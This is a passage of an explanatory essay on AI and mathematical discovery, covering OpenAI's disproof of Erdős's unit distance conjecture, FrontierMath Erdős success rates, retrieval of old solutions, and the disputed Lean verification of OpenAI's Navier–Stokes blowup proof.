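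Anthropic says it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, the company accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims only to have found the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group found that pattern more than a year ago.

The agents may have found the pattern independently. Mestre himself says that coincidences happen and that everyone in the field is doing similar work. The model could also have learned about the system from another source, such as a 2023 patent filing that covers the enzymes and lists Mestre as a co-inventor. Outsiders can't confirm or rule out these explanations without the agents' records and details of the training data, and Anthropic's report didn't include the exact prompts.

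If the agents did find the pattern independently, it would be good evidence that they can notice something nobody told them to look for, even though Mestre found it first. The discovery would still not be a new theory, because nobody yet knows what the system does. Finding out will require a hypothesis about its function and laboratory experiments to test it.

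## What do AI solutions to open mathematical problems show?

The dispute over the enzyme system is hard to settle because Claude may have seen part of the answer. An open problem in mathematics is a cleaner test, because there is no known solution to copy and mathematicians can check a proof line by line. But Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn in *FrontierMath Erdős* that even a famous open problem may be solved by "a small tweak of existing methods", and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

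### Dots an inch apart

In 1946 Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of problems, asked for the largest number of pairs that can be exactly an inch apart when $n$ dots are drawn on a sheet of paper. With nine dots, a straight line gives eight such pairs and a three-by-three grid gives 12, as Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains.

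He beat the plain grid by shrinking it. If neighbouring dots are a fifth of an inch apart, two dots are an inch apart when they are five steps apart in a straight line, or three steps across and four up, because $3^2+4^2=5^2$. A dot in the middle of a large grid then has 12 partners instead of four, so $n$ dots have almost $6n$ pairs instead of $2n$. By choosing the spacing carefully, Erdős got about

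$$n^{1+C/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $C$ is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, though very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above zero.

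The construction comes from algebraic number theory, which studies what happens to things like factorisation when one enlarges the ordinary number system. Erdős's grid corresponds to the numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model used much larger systems, in which each number has $f$ complex coordinates instead of one, so the numbers form a grid in a high-dimensional space. In the version by Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, the argument goes roughly like this:

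1. Find a system with many numbers whose size is exactly 1 in every coordinate. Call them unit steps.
2. Take all the grid points within a fixed distance of the centre in every coordinate. Adding a unit step to a point that isn't too near the edge gives another of these points.
3. Keep only one coordinate of each point. A single complex number is a point in the plane, and two points that differ by a unit step are now exactly 1 apart.

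The number of points is at most $A^f$ and twice the number of pairs is at least $B^f$, where $A$ and $B$ don't depend on $f$. If $B$ is larger than $A$, then

$$\frac{\log(2\times\text{pairs})}{\log(\text{points})}\;\ge\;\frac{\log B}{\log A}\;>\;1$$

If $A$ were 100 and $B$ were 110, for example, the number of pairs would grow at least as fast as $n^{1.02}$. The hard part is to let $f$ grow without limit while $A$ and $B$ stay fixed. The proof does this using infinite towers of number systems. Work that Golod and Shafarevich published in the 1960s implies that these towers exist.

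### How hard was it?

According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), one OpenAI researcher used the model and two others verified the proof. OpenAI then asked outside mathematicians to check it, and nine of them wrote the paper by Alon and colleagues. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. This version assumes two earlier theorems without proving them. Together, these checks leave little reason to doubt the result.

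Tim Gowers, a Fields Medallist and one of the nine, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* "without any hesitation". He had misheard the news and spent an evening believing that the model had proved Erdős's conjecture, and he was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample instead. A proof would probably have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

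Gowers suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take up $k$ bits and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k+t$$

because someone without the hints could try all $2^k$ possible sets of them. Ten bits allow about a thousand sets, and 40 bits allow about a trillion. For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to use ever-larger number systems while keeping the primes involved small. Gowers guesses that this is a fairly short list. He thinks the proof by Guth and Katz for a closely related problem would need a longer one, though he says he is speculating. If he is right, a patient system with a wide knowledge of the literature has a large advantage on the first kind of problem and much less on the second.

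Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had also tried to find a counterexample. He thought of using ever-larger number systems but found the idea "very scary", because it takes a lot of time and often doesn't work out. Will Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger system and take more and more of its points. This gives the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever system one picks, so there was little reason to expect that a series of larger systems would help. Tsimerman thinks AI systems may have an advantage because they can "play for longer and in more treacherous waters", and he warns against calling a proof obvious once it is finished.

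Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the same experts would have found the counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent reading the model's proof. Nobody had a reason to assemble them, because nearly everyone believed Erdős was right. If she is right, the model succeeded partly because it kept looking for a counterexample after people had stopped.

People soon improved on the result. The model used many primes, and Sawin saw that one was enough. The model's proof gave no value for $\delta$. The short proof by Alon and colleagues gives about $6\times10^{-38}$, and Sawin raised it to 0.014 with a refined argument. Even with that value, the improvement for a million points is only a factor of about 1.2, so the new arrangements matter only when $n$ is enormous. Four mathematicians, including Thomas Bloom, then used related techniques on another Erdős conjecture, which says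 roughly that a set of numbers must have many different sums or many different products. They disproved a version for real numbers, but the version for whole numbers is still open.

### Success rates

Neither a single success nor a batch of them shows how many problems a model tried. On 1 August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced results on ten problems, several of them posed by Erdős, but as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, such announcements leave out the failures. Calculating a success rate requires a list of problems fixed in advance. Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, and companies have used it as a test. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports two surveys by teams at Google DeepMind, and the last two rows of the table below come from Adamczewski and Bloom.

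| Test | Problems tried | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, January 2026 | about 700 conjectures | 4, and old solutions to 9 more |
| DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, one attempt each | 68 | 2 by GPT-6 Astra, none by four other models |
| FrontierMath Erdős, further attempts by GPT-6 Astra | 68 | 5 in total |

The nine in the second row are formal statements from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the problems as unambiguously solved. Whether a fifth was solved depended on what Erdős meant by "density". The other two are still open because the agent settled only some of the parts or a variant of the question.

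For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom picked the problems that seemed hardest and most interesting. Solving any one of them would earn a human a paper in a leading journal. Each model had $300 and 72 hours per problem, with no internet access, and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. Only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved any. The researchers then gave it further attempts, some with larger budgets, which brought the number of solved problems to five and raised the total cost from about $20,000 to over $220,000. It made two to five attempts at each of 56 of the remaining conjectures, and all 172 attempts failed.

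One of the five dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. Every selection from the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different sum. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of $n$ such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best construction before Astra's had brought the fraction down to 0.22. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as one likes, so the conjecture is false.

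Astra solved two of the five problems on every attempt, one in six out of six and the other in four out of four. The researchers' first impression is that the solutions to each problem contain three distinct arguments. A model that had memorised a hidden solution would be more likely to repeat it each time.

These scores may understate what the models can do, since a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of problems. Another project, First Proof, used research problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. In its second round, four AI systems wrote ordinary proofs, and expert referees passed at least one attempt at seven of the ten problems.

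### Old answers and a discouraging prompt

Retrieval is clearest when a model finds a solution that was already published. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

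Two months later, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price believed that GPT-5.2 had solved Problem 333. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it himself in a 1977 paper. In DeepMind's first survey, forgotten solutions outnumbered new ones nine to four. These cases are poor evidence of reasoning because it isn't always clear whether the model remembered the solution or worked it out itself.

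Barreto and Price also noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to present the problem as easier than it was. This is only the experience of two users, but it would make sense for a system that first learned by predicting text, because the words "this is an open problem" rarely come before a solution in articles and textbooks. People react in a similar way, and the consensus about the unit distance conjecture discouraged experts for decades.

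In January 2026, the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, and this time nobody found an earlier solution. So the model could sometimes solve an open problem, but whether it did depended on how someone described the task. This shows that the model was unreliable, not that it lacked the ability.

### What a correct proof says about the process

Readers can check each step of a proof, but the proof doesn't show how the model found those steps, how many other attempts failed, or which sources the model used.

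OpenAI published what it calls an abridged version of the model's chain of thought for the unit distance problem. Quanta Magazine describes it as a "rewritten summary", which two human experts produced with help from Codex, another OpenAI model. According to Scientific American, no outside experts have seen the original. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, found that most of the text is about constructing a counterexample. The model went through many ideas quickly and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. The text includes the line "Number fields deserve a closer look." However, the editing may have made the search look more orderly than it was.

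Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the text at face value. He told Quanta Magazine that the model reasons "like a human would", and that it didn't use Lean because people don't either. Kambhampati, who hypothesises that models do approximate retrieval, compares such text to mumbling to oneself to jog one's memory. In his view, the words help the model retrieve something useful, and their meaning hardly matters. He doubts that a model describes its steps before it gives a solution, because that would be much harder than guessing the solution.

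His last point applies better to a sum than to a proof. A model could guess the answer 9 in the apple problem, but guessing that Erdős was wrong would not have solved the unit distance problem, because the model also had to produce a valid argument.

Nearly all the ingredients of that argument were already in the literature, which supports Kambhampati to some extent. But the model also had to make them fit together. The construction needs two kinds of prime numbers. The first kind keeps the tower of number systems infinite but spreads the grid points out. The second kind supplies the unit steps, but too many of these primes would make the tower stop. With $\ell$ primes of the first kind, the loss from spreading the points grows roughly like $e^{c\,\ell\log\ell}$ for some constant $c$, while the tower stays infinite with a number of primes of the second kind proportional to $\ell^2$. Each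 prime of the second kind doubles the supply of unit steps, so for large $\ell$ the gain outweighs the loss. A model that only produced text resembling a proof would be unlikely to get this balance right.

Alon and colleagues call this part of the model's argument "unnecessarily subtle". Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already shown how to get infinitely many primes of the second kind at once, which makes the balancing unnecessary. A model that only reproduced the nearest published result would presumably have used this easier argument. But the model did use a weaker version of their method, and Victor Wang thinks its chain of thought probably shows that it drew on their work.

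The paper that OpenAI released doesn't help to settle this, because it omits some closely related earlier work. Wood told Scientific American that it would be "professional malpractice" for a person who knew that work not to cite it. The steps of the proof are valid, but a reader can't tell whether the model recalled an idea or derived it independently.

The proof is strong evidence that a model can combine sound steps to reach a new conclusion, but it doesn't count strongly against approximate retrieval. Kambhampati's hypothesis sets no limit on how much adapting and checking of parts still counts as retrieval, so almost any proof is compatible with it.

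### Models with and without help

"Solved by AI" covers very different divisions of work between people and AI. According to both Bubeck and the paper by Alon and colleagues, the model that solved the unit distance problem generated the mathematics in one go, and people then used Codex to improve the presentation. This is the strongest example of a model working alone, although OpenAI had tried its models on a collection of Erdős problems and announced the one success.

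Price's method takes more human effort. He asks a chatbot for a solution, has a fresh copy of the chatbot check it, and repeats this until a solution looks workable. He says he can't verify the final result himself. For Problem 728, Barreto used a separate AI tool, Aristotle, to check the logic.

In DeepMind's second survey and in FrontierMath Erdős, the model works as an agent alongside Lean and can keep trying until it has a valid proof or runs out of money. A model that produces a correct proof only once in 200 attempts will almost certainly produce at least one in 1,000 attempts, and Lean picks it out automatically. Without Lean, somebody would have to read 1,000 proofs, nearly all of them wrong. The system's final submissions can therefore be completely reliable even if the model is usually mistaken.

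### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI's largest effort so far concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can. According to company figures collected in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), about 10,000 agents produced the proof in 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens, and a second model took another 17 hours to translate it into Lean. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports OpenAI's estimate that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort.

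The proof gives the fluid a smooth push from outside, which mathematicians call forcing. Joseph Howlett writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seems eligible for the prize, but only through a controversial loophole, presumably the use of forcing. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) lists earlier blow-ups with forcing by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Zheng. It also cites one by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University for the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour about that work, and it acknowledges that Alpöge and Buckmaster solved the Euler problem with forcing first.

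Mathematicians who spoke to NPR in late September believed the 166-page proof was technically correct. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, no outsider had announced a check of the Lean code by 20 September, including whether it states the prize problem correctly. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) cites sections of OpenAI's manuscript, so others have at least begun to work with it.

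In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) have since reported a different problem, that the written proof doesn't match the Lean version. For one estimate, the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function and the Lean version requires five. Another estimate differs in both its content and the argument for it. They conclude that Lean hasn't checked the written proof, though they accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and don't claim that the written proof is wrong.

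They also give a simple example of how this can happen. The expression $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x$ is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a proof of this that wrongly factored the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. Astra used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted it might conclude that the original argument was sound.

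### Choosing a problem and inventing concepts

In all these cases, somebody other than the model posed the question. Erdős asked about the dots, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of many vaguely stated problems, and companies chose which problems to try. The models made smaller choices. One good choice was to look for a counterexample to a conjecture that most experts believed, which counts against Felin and Holweg's claim that a model can't go against the majority of its data.

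Choosing the question can be the harder part of research. Daniel Litt, who checked the unit distance proof, says that in his own work, discovering what the crucial intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them. He also says that people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, while AI systems go through whole lists and solve some fraction. Adamczewski and Bloom say that their benchmark doesn't measure the ability to find problems.

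None of the solutions is known to have introduced a major new concept either. Bubeck himself said that the unit distance model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Bloom thinks the result shows that number theory is more relevant to geometry than people suspected, but that it provides no powerful new geometric tools. The proof by Guth and Katz did provide such tools, which led to solutions of many further problems.

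Mathematicians have learned even less from the Navier–Stokes proof so far. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said that it was very difficult to get any human understanding out of the proof. That may change as people rewrite it, as they did with the unit distance proof.

Gowers doesn't expect the remaining gap to last. He guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. This guess will be hard to test, because Lean can check whether a proof is valid but not whether a question is interesting.
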